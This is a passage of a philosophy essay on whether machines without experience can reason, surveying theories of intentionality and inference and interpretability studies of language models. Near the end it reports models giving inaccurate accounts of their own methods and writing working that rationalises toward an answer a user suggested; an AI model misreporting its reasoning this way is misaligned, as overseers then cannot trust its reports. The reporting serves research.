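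Dennett denied that this makes beliefs a useful fiction. He argued that the intentional stance works because it picks out "real patterns" that a purely physical description would miss. He also rejected any deep difference between original and derived intentionality, holding that human thoughts get their aboutness from natural selection much as a machine's states get theirs from its designers.

### Does a pocket calculator add?

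A calculator that shows 391 for 17 times 23 has passed through states that depend on which keys somebody pressed, so those states carry information about the keys. But an engineer who knew what the keys meant wired those states to the display. The meaning of the symbols explains the engineer's choices, and the calculator has learnt nothing. Dretske's definition of information also fits arithmetic badly. Since 17 times 23 must be 391, the probability that it is 391 is 1 given any state of any object, so by that definition every object carries the information.

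In "Machines and the Mental", a 1985 address, Dretske denied that computers solve problems, prove theorems or even add. He held that people do these things with the help of computers. He argued that a computer's symbols have meaning only for its users, so their meaning plays no part in explaining what the machine does. This objection is about meaning rather than feeling, and his theory of learning suggests how a different machine might avoid it.

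Millikan's approach makes a stronger case that a calculator's states are about numbers. Manufacturers keep making circuits that multiply correctly, so that is the circuits' function, and a calculator that shows 381 has malfunctioned even if nobody is looking. But the circuits have this function only because people wanted sums done, and only a person uses the answer. On Dennett's view, one could say that the calculator wants to display the right product and believes somebody has entered 17, but we can predict the same display more simply from the instruction manual, so attributing the belief adds almost nothing.

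Whether the calculator adds therefore depends on what adding is. If adding is reliably producing the numeral for the sum of two given numerals, the calculator adds. If the numerals must also stand for numbers to whoever is adding, then people do the adding and use the calculator as a tool, like an abacus. Both sides agree about what happens in the circuits, so examining them would not settle the question.

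Even on the generous reading, the calculator is weak evidence for machine belief. Suppose a shopkeeper works out that she has 391 tins. If a delivery note lists 319, she notices the conflict, counts again and changes her order. She accepts the number, and it affects what else she thinks and does. The calculator just displays 391 until somebody presses "clear". It shows that one activity people describe in mental terms can happen without experience, but it lacks much of what reaching a conclusion involves.

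Sceptics also tend to choose unrepresentative machines as examples. In *Neurosurgeon Outlines Why Machines Can't Think* (2018), Michael Egnor points out that a word processor handles "broccoli tastes good" and "broccoli tastes bad" in the same way. He concludes that computation takes no account of meaning and that people supply all the meaning it seems to have. He is right about word processors, which were designed to store any sentence. But a program that planned dinners would have to treat the two sentences differently, so his example is weak evidence about computation in general.

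### Simulating and doing

A simulated storm makes nothing wet because a storm consists of moving air and water, which the program lacks. But a simulated calculator still gives a usable answer, because calculation consists of getting from some symbols to others by a rule, and a program that goes through all the steps has done that. Chess is like calculation in this respect, since checkmate on a screen is still checkmate, while digestion is like the storm.

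Functionalists hold that only a state's role matters, so they group reasoning with calculation and chess, where a simulation is the real thing. Searle holds that thought depends on the causal powers of brains, so he groups it with storms and digestion, where a simulation isn't. Comparing reasoning with these cases can't settle the dispute, because each side classifies reasoning by the theory it already holds. The comparison also assumes aboutness, since a simulated calculator gives the right answer only if its digits stand for a number.

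A program could simulate a weather forecaster, including the way she weighs one pressure reading against another. If it receives this morning's readings from Bergen, it produces a forecast for Bergen. That forecast may be right about the real rain there, even though simulated rain would not make anything wet. A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the program produced a forecast without anybody forecasting anything. Whether the sceptic is right makes no difference to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, but it is the point at issue in premise 2.

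Imitating a process doesn't always mean carrying it out. A recording of someone reciting her times tables gives correct answers without calculating them. Luca and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, use a similar distinction against Searle. They agree that his Chinese Room only simulates understanding, but they attribute this to its primitive rule book, which contains no model of how meanings are related. A system with such a model might understand without experiencing anything. They also make the much more contentious claim that quantum mathematics describes the structure of meaning, but their explanation of why the room doesn't understand doesn't depend on it.

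### Do language models meet the conditions?

Training repeatedly adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that it predicts text better, without anyone wiring in the answers. If a state inside the model comes to control its output, that may be because of what the state carries information about, so Dretske's reason for dismissing the calculator doesn't obviously apply to language models.

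Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions drawn from different theories of representation:

- internal states carry information about the world;
- those states help to cause the output;
- they combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning;
- relations among them mirror relations among the things represented;
- a process of selection produced them.

They argue that language models meet all five requirements, partly because researchers have altered a model's internal states and changed its output in the expected way. They grant that some of the evidence is negative, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the requirements to a degree. Meeting the requirements is also weaker than satisfying a complete theory, since each may be necessary but not sufficient.

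Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act, and they leave the question open. Programs that write software now break a goal into parts, test their work and revise their plans, so it is natural to say that they believe and want things. But users set the goals, many systems start each session afresh, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate short-lived agent, or that the answers might shift because the model always aims to please the user. The second suggestion needs independent evidence, because almost any inconsistency would fit it.

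Goldstein and Levinstein also consider Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but within a conversation the model can use new information, such as a bridge closure, to plan another route. They think this is enough for temporary beliefs, even if the knowledge stored in the weights cannot change in the same way.

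Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are bolder in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the observation that models answer questions and make suggestions, rather than testing models against theories of mind. They argue that answering a question implies knowing something, and knowing something implies believing it, so models have beliefs. They make a similar case for desires and intentions. The problem is in the first step, because a departure board at a station also answers a question, in a sense, and it believes nothing. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a chatbot answers follow-up questions on almost any subject, but they would then have to explain why that range matters, which is hard to do without the kind of theory they hoped to avoid.

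Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more modest position in *Deflating Deflationism*. They reject the argument that a model has no beliefs because it only predicts the next word. A model that correctly continues "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both predicting a word and completing a piece of reasoning. They are more cautious about failures on reworded problems. Such failures are evidence that the model lacks an ability, but people who can reason also make systematic mistakes.

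They do accept this kind of debunking for reports of experience. Training text is full of people describing their feelings, which plausibly explains why models produce such descriptions, whether or not they feel anything. Belief is different because the evidence for it can come from how a model uses a piece of information on a problem it hasn't encountered before, rather than from the model's saying "I believe".

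Grzankowski and colleagues base their position on a distinction between demanding and undemanding mental states. They count consciousness as demanding and think current systems probably lack it. Belief may be undemanding. On one account derived from Fodor, a belief is an internal state that has content and plays the right causal role. They allow that human belief may involve more than this, but hold that a state meeting only these conditions would still be mental. A defender of premise 2 can deny that such a state is a belief, but must then show that reasoning requires the richer kind. That would be harder to show if a machine drew good conclusions using only the simpler states.

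Henry Shevlin, who co-wrote that paper, develops the idea in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). He distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, which depend mainly on what it does. Mental imagery is a deep concept. Some people who report having no imagery can still do the tasks that others do by picturing things, and we say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind. Shevlin suggests that belief is shallower, and that machines are therefore better candidates for belief than for nausea or pain.

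Shevlin's three frameworks treat language models as mindless machines, mere role-players or minimal cognitive agents. The role-play view explains why a model running a small shop in Anthropic's offices announced that it would deliver goods in a blue blazer. But human role-play needs an actor with real intentions, and it is hard to explain how a model takes in new information and pursues a task without crediting it with something similar. Shevlin therefore favours treating models as minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs that come in degrees. He sets aside both consciousness and the more demanding theories of intentionality, so his argument can't refute the view that all aboutness comes from experience. Neither can the arguments of Cappelen and Dever, who leave out consciousness, or of Goldstein and Levinstein, who mostly consider theories that explain representation physically.

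### Is belief this cheap?

If a system has beliefs whenever attributing them helps us predict what it will do, then chess computers have beliefs, and Dennett accepted this. Shevlin thinks that what people and chess computers have in common explains little, whereas a language model's states cover most subjects that people write about and can combine to guide action. He also notes that human beliefs vary. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet they often don't draw the conclusions one would expect. If belief has many dimensions, a chess computer can score low, but above zero, on most of them.

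That reply doesn't help with Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table. Its behaviour would fit the intentional stance perfectly, but hardly anyone thinks it would believe what it said. An interpretationist has to either accept that it has beliefs or add a condition about its internal workings. Adding a condition seems better, but it means giving up the idea that prediction is all that matters. Millière and Buckner point out that actual language models are not such tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

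### Does training supply the right function?

A different objection to Dretske's and Millikan's accounts is that a model might acquire functions in training that concern only words. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues, much as Krzanowski does, that pre-training, the first stage of training, rewards probable text whether or not it is true. The model's states would then have the function of tracking text about rain rather than rain itself.

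Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world may be a means of predicting text, just as knowing some physics helps in predicting a physics textbook. Similarly, evolution selects for leaving descendants, but the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping is how hearts helped animals leave descendants. So a process that selects for one thing can produce parts with other functions. But this doesn't show which functions a model's states have. Rain and text about rain usually go together, so, as with the toad, it's unclear which of the two a state is about.

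Later training offers a better answer. One place *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) looks for functions that involve the world is fine-tuning, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that if raters mark down false answers, this training pushes the model to match the world. Raters can be wrong or prefer flattery, so it pushes the model towards what people approve of, and only partly towards truth. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The program rejects a wrong answer however plausible it sounds. If Dretske or Millikan is right about what representation is, this kind of training comes closest to supplying it, at least for the subjects it covers.

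None of these accounts refutes phenomenal intentionality theory, but each gives an unconscious machine a way to have states that are about things. The choice between them depends on these assumptions:

| Position | What it must assume about intentionality | What it must assume about mental states |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unconscious could conclude | Any possible aboutness consists in experience or derives from it | A conclusion needs content that comes from the thinker's own experience |
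| Dretske | Learning can give a state the function of carrying information, whether or not anything is felt | A belief guides behaviour because of what it indicates |
| Millikan | Selection or learning fixes what a state is for, and so when it is wrong | A state with the right history and use can be a belief without being felt |
| Dennett | Original and derived aboutness do not differ deeply | Having beliefs is behaving in a pattern that attributing them reliably predicts |
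| Grzankowski and colleagues | Some account that doesn't mention experience is true of at least some contents | Belief has a lean form that is still mental |

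## Must a reasoner be aware of its reasons?

Rebecca Lowe would deny that a machine reasons if it moves between states about rain, bridges or prime numbers without being aware of why it does so. She thinks that reasoning, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires an inner life and a "self-aware deliberative element", and that AI has neither, though she admires what it produces. In her 2026 essay in The Pursuit of Liberalism, she proposes putting "zombie" in front of verbs like "reason" whenever people apply them to AI, so that a chatbot does zombie reasoning, zombie evaluating and even zombie selecting.

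### Lowe's three cases

Lowe describes three cases in which self-awareness is missing. In the first, an evil scientist takes away someone's self-awareness for five minutes and manipulates their brain into receiving and ordering signals until it produces a neat set of conclusions. In the second, a doctor taps a patient's knee with a mallet and the leg jumps. In the third, a driver's hands turn the wheel while the driver hardly attends to the road. Lowe expects readers to agree that none of these people is reasoning.

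A reader who commented on the essay replies that the cases don't isolate self-awareness, because they also remove things like planning and the integration of information. The knee is the clearest example. It jumps whether or not there is a reason to, and would do so even if the patient had been offered money to keep still. In the first case, if the scientist controls how the brain orders the signals, its conclusions depend on his plans, not on evidence. Both cases lack sensitivity to reasons, the ability to reach different conclusions given different evidence. Readers who agree with Lowe's verdicts may be reacting to that lack.

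Because the driver's hands respond to the road, it is less obvious that he isn't reasoning. If he takes the exit for his office on a Saturday, when he meant to go to the beach, his plan had no effect on what he did. But if he moves over early because traffic is building ahead, many people would say that he worked something out without attending to it.

Someone can have awareness without sensitivity. A man who is set on buying a sports car might carefully list its advantages and drawbacks, aware that he is deliberating, and buy it regardless of what he finds. People call this rationalising, so self-aware deliberation isn't enough for reasoning. Whether sensitivity is enough without awareness is harder to say, and none of Lowe's cases clearly tests this.

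Lowe also treats self-awareness, experience and being alive as if they always came together. A newborn baby may feel pain without being aware of itself as a thinker. Even if reasoning requires self-awareness, it requires experience only if self-awareness does, and Lowe doesn't argue for that step.

Her other reason for reserving the word is moral. Someone who reasons about whether to kill and then kills may deserve blame, but something incapable of reasoning never could. This may be true, but it doesn't follow that anything we can't blame is unable to reason. The commenter points out that children may respond to reasons better than some adults do and still be less blameworthy. A machine might likewise reason but lack something else that blame requires.

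### The taking condition

Paul Boghossian has developed the link between reasoning and responsibility further. In an example from his *What is inference?* (2012), he wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The inference is quick and easy, but he regards it as something he does, unlike the automatic processing by which people see that one object is further away than another.

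He holds that all inference meets the taking condition, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. Smithies quotes this view in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* and rejects it.

The condition is meant to separate inferring a thought from merely being caused to have it. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought causes the second. Yet according to Boghossian, he hasn't inferred the second from the first, because he doesn't take the first to support the second. If someone told him that his fun was no evidence of suffering, he could agree and keep both thoughts.

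Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, says that the inferences that matter to a theory of knowledge have three features: the premises become the thinker's reason for believing the conclusion, the belief then rests on good or bad reasons, and the thinker is responsible for having reasoned well or badly. He treats responsibility as a separate requirement because digestion can also be good or bad, but nobody holds a person directly responsible for it.

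Boghossian uses the third feature to exclude machines, because people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, but at best their designers, builders or users. He excludes the human visual system and most likely all nonhuman animals on similar grounds. He acknowledges that he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him, and he allows that transitions sensitive to content may explain what people are tempted to call inference in machines and animals. His exclusion of machines therefore leaves open whether they could do something very like inferring for which nobody would hold them responsible.

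Mark Richard, whom Boghossian discusses, connects responsibility with reasoning in a less demanding way. Suppose a lamp won't light and it occurs to Richard that he probably pulled a wire loose when he changed the bulb. He didn't observe or control the process that produced this thought. But he can accept the thought, reject it or check whether it follows, so it makes sense to hold him responsible for keeping it. On this account, the inference can be automatic as long as the thinker can review the result.

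### Does the taking have to be conscious?

In slow, explicit reasoning, a person can consciously notice that one thing supports another. Anders Nes, in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, argues that someone who consciously infers one fact from another senses the first as meaning the second, in the way that smoke means fire. This plausibly describes how such moments feel. But his account is about conscious inference, so it leaves open whether an unconscious process could be inference of another kind.

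Boghossian accepts that quick inferences, like the one about the wet streets, seem to involve no explicit thought about support. He says the same of a child playing hide and seek who reasons that Jill wouldn't have leant her bicycle against the tree she was hiding behind. The child may not even be able to think about whether premises support conclusions. He answers that these reasoners tacitly take their premises to support their conclusions, and he compares this to the way long-term plans and standing beliefs guide people who aren't thinking about them.

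Boghossian still requires a kind of self-awareness. In a passage that Siegel quotes, he says that a person who reasons is aware, or can become aware, of why they are moving from one belief to another. This requirement concerns what information the reasoner can access, so it is closer to access consciousness than to experience. The requirement as he states it doesn't mention feeling, though he may well think that only conscious beings could meet it.

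### The Tortoise's notebook

The taking condition faces an old puzzle. In Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a tortoise challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept the conclusion of a simple argument about the sides of a triangle. The same puzzle arises for the inference about the wet streets, which has the form logicians call modus ponens: P; if P then Q; therefore Q.

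- A: It rained last night.
- B: If it rained last night, the streets are wet.
- Z: The streets are wet.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles thinks that it must have missed the connection, so he asks it to accept another claim:

- C: If A and B are true, Z is true.

The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But the Tortoise now has three premises, and it wants to know why accepting all three obliges it to accept Z. Achilles can only supply another:

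- D: If A, B and C are true, Z is true.

The Tortoise accepts D as well and asks the same question. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

The Tortoise never draws the conclusion, however many claims it accepts. At some point, a reasoner has to go from the premises to the conclusion without adopting another premise that permits the move. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just believing C, the claim that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, then the taking condition puts every reasoner in the Tortoise's position.

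Boghossian distinguishes two versions of the problem. The first is about how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. If she infers that they do, that inference needs a taking of its own, and so on without end. He replies that in basic cases she doesn't infer it, because she has a vivid intellectual impression that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion must be true too. The second is about how the taking leads her to the conclusion, since reasoning from it would be another inference. He gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When it comes to her left, she hits a backhand without working out that her intention calls for one.

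The tennis example shows that a general state can guide someone without a further inference. But a critic can then ask why A and B couldn't lead straight to Z in the same way, without any taking. Boghossian uses the example of the depressive to argue that a taking is needed, because he sees nothing else to distinguish inference from one judgement regularly following another. So the dispute depends on whether anything else could distinguish them.

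A defender of premise 2 could use the appeal to a vivid impression. If reasoning must begin with an impression that the premises support the conclusion, and impressions are experiences, then an unconscious machine can't begin to reason. But this argument would hold only if reasoning depends on how the impression feels, so that merely registering the connection wouldn't be enough. It would also have to cover the child and the quick thinker, who have no explicit impression of support and for whom Boghossian appeals to something tacit instead.

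### Following a rule without reflecting on it

Many philosophers conclude from Carroll's story that inferring is a skill. In a remark quoted on Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, Winch writes that learning to infer "is learning to do something", not just being taught how propositions are logically related. He thinks the same is true of human activities generally, because no further rules can sum up how to apply an activity's rules properly. Crispin Wright (2012), who commented on an early version of Boghossian's paper, thinks we should drop the taking condition, and compares inference with rational action.

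On John Broome's account of active reasoning, a thinker follows a rule in operating on the contents of her conscious attitudes, but she doesn't need to believe that the rule is a good one. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum don't require the attitudes to be conscious either. On their account, as Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager explain in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), a move between two thoughts is an inference if both thoughts are structured like sentences, a rule built into the mind applies to them because of that structure, and nothing else intervenes to cause the move. A mind with modus ponens built in would go from A and B to Z, and would reason the same way about trains or tigers. The rule doesn't have to be written in the notebook, because it is how the mind operates on the claims there.

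This avoids the regress and doesn't require experience. It may require too little, since a short program that applied modus ponens to any sentences about the world would qualify as a reasoner if its symbols had meaning. It also needs an account of which rule is built in, which is the problem of addition and quus again. *Inference and the taking condition* (2018) rejects the attempt to rescue the taking condition by treating inference as rule-following. It proposes that taking is an aspect of the attitude of believing, so no separate belief is needed.

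### The kind clerk

Susanna Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* gives the kind of examples that Lowe's argument lacked, in which people respond to reasons without knowing what those reasons are. Someone queuing at a post office listens to the clerk talk to the customer in front, and it strikes him that she is kind. He couldn't say what gave him that idea, but he is responding to a combination of her words, tone of voice, expressions and the way she handles the parcels.

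Siegel thinks this is an inference because his conclusion depends on his grounds for it. Whether his judgement is reasonable depends on whether the clerk's voice and manner are good evidence of kindness. Siegel grants that he may think *something* about the clerk shows kindness, but that vague thought can't explain his conclusion, since the clerk's voice and manner led him to it. He might instead have a hidden belief that precisely those features indicate kindness, but Siegel doubts that such a belief would add anything to the fact that he responds to them.

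Siegel also has an answer to Boghossian's challenge about association. Someone who notices that it is getting dark may remember to buy light bulbs because they associate "dark" with "light". They are responding to the concept of darkness, so any other thought about darkness might have had the same effect. In inference, a person responds to the information that something is the case. She concludes that a thinker can acknowledge that evidence supports a claim simply by responding to the evidence in the right way, just as people can be rightly indignant without being able to say what offended them.

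Boghossian's best reply is that the man in the queue tacitly takes the clerk's manner as a reason to think she is kind. Suppose he learns that the post office trains its clerks to speak like that, and he becomes less sure of her kindness. This suggests that he had been treating her manner as a sign of kindness, even if he never thought so. The reply works well if he could recognise this on reflection. But Siegel stipulates that he can't become aware of it, so Boghossian must either give up his self-awareness requirement or deny that the man inferred anything. Denying it seems wrong, because people criticise judgements of this kind. For example, an employer who marks applicants down for their accents without realising it has drawn a bad conclusion from what he heard.

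Siegel doesn't analyse the special kind of response that makes something an inference, and she doubts that anyone can explain it in other psychological terms. This is the weak point of her account, and it makes it hard to tell whether a machine responds in this way. The man in the queue, like Nes outside the café, is conscious of other things, so the example doesn't show that a reasoner could be unaware of everything.

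Siegel also describes a virtual reality experiment that suggests that experience may contribute little on its own. Participants had to pick tall yellow blocks from a conveyor belt and move them to one side. Sometimes a tall block shrank after a participant picked it up, and many participants still put it with the tall ones even though they were looking straight at it. Siegel presumes for the sake of illustration that they experienced the block as short. If so, they had the experience and the evidence but didn't respond to either.

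### Does ChatGPT respond to its evidence?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, use sensitivity to evidence to argue against machine thought. Their argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

Both premises can be true if ChatGPT doesn't think, though they look contradictory. Here, a thinker is "rational" if, in most cases, its premises entail or support its conclusions. The argument for the second premise concerns what evidence ChatGPT could have. If its evidence is only about which words tend to follow which, it would be drawing a conclusion about a city from a fact about the word "Paris", and that fact doesn't support the conclusion. Its conclusions might also be about words, in which case it could infer correctly but would learn nothing about the world. The second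 premise depends on the claim that a model's states are about text alone, which Goldstein and Levinstein, among others, dispute.

In support of the first premise, Stoljar and Zhang imagine someone whose conclusions never fit any of their evidence. Stoljar and Zhang think it better to describe this person as not a thinker than as an extraordinarily irrational one. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a mistake in a pupil's proof concludes that the pupil inferred badly, not that the pupil made no inference. Since inferring is a way of thinking, anything that infers irrationally thinks.

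This reply is right about single mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang are describing someone who never gets anything right. If a pupil's answers bore no relation to any of the questions, the teacher might wonder whether he was doing mathematics. To show that he was, the teacher would have to find a pattern in his errors, such as a bad rule he applied consistently. So the reply succeeds when there is such a pattern but is less convincing when there isn't.

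Gottlieb and colleagues also suggest that if language models think, they probably think only by association. They classify a transition between two thoughts by what can change it. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it from then on. Learning that somebody had poisoned that particular plate doesn't help, because reasons don't dislodge an association. Smelling the fish repeatedly without falling ill can weaken it, which psychologists call extinction. So can counterconditioning, which pairs the smell with something pleasant. If only these methods can directly change a transition, it is probably associative.

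Both methods resemble ways of training a model. If a toy model has learnt to follow "sleep" with "furiously" and developers train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it gradually stops, much as in extinction. If a model tells users that their questions are stupid, human raters can give those answers low scores until it stops, which is like counterconditioning.

A conversation is harder to fit into this account. Given a prompt in which 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like association. But they argue that the model isn't responding to reasons either, because responding to a reason requires believing it. A model's beliefs would have to be stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation, so nothing a user types could become a belief.

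The weakest step in their argument is the one from fixed weights to insensitivity to reasons. A person with severe amnesia might form no lasting memories and still use the timetable in front of her to decide which train to catch. She believes the times listed for as long as she needs them, and changes her plan if someone points out that the timetable is last year's. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that models can have similar temporary beliefs. If they are right, fixed weights don't show that a model is insensitive to reasons, and only experiments on what happens inside it during a conversation could settle whether it is.

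None of this depends on whether the model feels anything. Stoljar and Zhang object that the model's evidence doesn't support its conclusions, and giving it experiences wouldn't by itself change that evidence. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely unconscious.

### Four things "reasoning" might require

A pharmacist reads that a patient is allergic to penicillin. She knows that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so she decides not to dispense it. Someone who says that she reasoned might have any of four requirements in mind:

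- **A valid transition:** her premises support her conclusion.
- **Sensitivity to reasons:** she would reconsider if the record turned out to be another patient's.
- **Self-awareness:** she knows, or can find out by reflecting, that she relied on the record.
- **Experience:** there is something it is like for her to realise that the drug is dangerous.

A printed chart of drugs and allergies can lead to the same correct answer with none of the other three. "Valid" must also include support from evidence that falls short of proof, and someone who reasons badly may not meet even this looser standard. The man at the post office is sensitive to his reasons but unaware of them, so if Siegel is right that the man makes an inference, reasoning doesn't always require self-awareness.

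If reasoning requires self-awareness, whether an unconscious machine can reason depends on which kind is required. If self-awareness is only the ability to access, check and report one's own reasons, a machine without experience might have it. If it has to be felt, no such machine could have it, and a defender of premise 2 would have to explain what the feeling adds to the pharmacist's reasoning when she can already check the record, catch the mistake and tell the doctor exactly why she won't dispense the drug.

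## What happens inside a language model when it works out an answer?

The pharmacist was sensitive to her reasons, and she could say what they were. Researchers can look for both abilities in a language model without deciding whether it feels anything. They can ask whether the model reaches its answer through intermediate steps, so that changing a step would change the answer. They can also ask whether the model has access to those steps, so that it can report them or use them for something else. These questions are easier to study in a model than in a brain because researchers can read and alter the model's internal states, which are lists of numbers, and run it again.

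### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer adds information, some of it drawn from earlier tokens. The last layer gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary, which completes one run of the model, called a forward pass. The program then picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

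Intermediate steps could therefore occur within one pass, as information builds up from layer to layer, though every pass has the same number of layers however hard the question is. The model could also write steps down for later passes to use. Asked whether a £40 coat with 25% off costs less than £32, a model might write that a quarter of 40 is 10, so the coat costs £30, before answering yes. Written working like this is called a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce long ones. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) counts OpenAI's o1 as the first such model.

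### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for steps within a single pass of one of the company's own models. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but the model might have memorised a similar sentence.

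Single neurons in a model usually have several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a more readable network to imitate the original. It has 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. They then traced how the features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely answer. The Dallas features also made "Austin" more likely directly, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

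This diagram described the imitation, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the text still said Dallas. A memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain that change. The result suggests that the model's answer depended on which state it represented as containing the city.

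The study is better evidence that such steps occur than of how often they occur. The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples are successes.

### The same question in later models

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a larger test on later Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they looked for the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. To find it, they calculated how a small change in the numbers at one layer affects the numbers at the last layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

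J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Here h is the list of numbers at a token. The averaging identifies what the model is generally able to output, which may differ from what it is about to output.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

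The "spider" pattern might already contain some "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate idea with swapping the answer itself. The first swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model used the idea of a spider before it had worked out the number of legs. Given a problem with more steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers.

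The failed swaps are harder to interpret. In most of them, the original pattern was weak. The model may have reached those answers in another way, or it may have represented the idea in a form the method misses, since the method covers only ideas with single-token names.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one pattern could serve several purposes. When they replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, all three answers changed to suit China. Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. For a functionalist, this flexibility is part of what makes a state a belief. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that each answer is still only an association, but they would have to explain how the same pattern leads to the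 right answer for each question.

### Does the written working drive the answer?

The circuit-tracing study also found that a model's account of its method can be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum as near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learnt to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learnt to add by a separate process.

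Unlike that explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could affect it. In another example, the researchers asked the same model to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that somebody had calculated the result by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the tracing showed that it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different result, the model produced working that led to that result instead, so it was rationalising, like the man who had already decided to buy the sports car.

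The suggestion didn't have this effect on an easier problem, where the intermediate step was the square root of 64. The model correctly wrote 8 whatever result the researchers suggested. So the same model's written working can accurately show how it calculated an answer in one case and be misleading in another, and readers may not be able to tell the difference from the text alone.

Written steps can also help a model for reasons that have little to do with their meaning. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 finding that meaningless filler can replace a chain of thought on some tasks with no loss of accuracy, though the model fails when it has neither. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) cites another study in which nonsensical chains of thought still improved performance on certain tasks. A higher score with a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model followed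 the steps it wrote.

There is better evidence that writing sometimes replaces internal steps. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active word patterns at each token in Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the strongest setting, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did much worse when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. The researchers think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to keep in its internal states.

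A model may also recognise that an argument is bad but fail to act on this. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested reasoning models, including the open model GPT-oss-20B, on worked solutions that had correct answers but sometimes invalid reasoning. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal states whether the reasoning was valid, then applied it to flawed solutions it had not been trained on. As the model wrote its assessment, its internal representation of whether the reasoning was valid tended to shift towards reflecting whether the answer was correct. The result suggests that these models have some sensitivity to whether premises support a conclusion, but that a correct answer can override it.

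### Can a model report its own states?

The addition example leaves open whether models ever have access to their own states. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) define a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. This definition doesn't require consciousness. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, so its report was not introspective by this definition.

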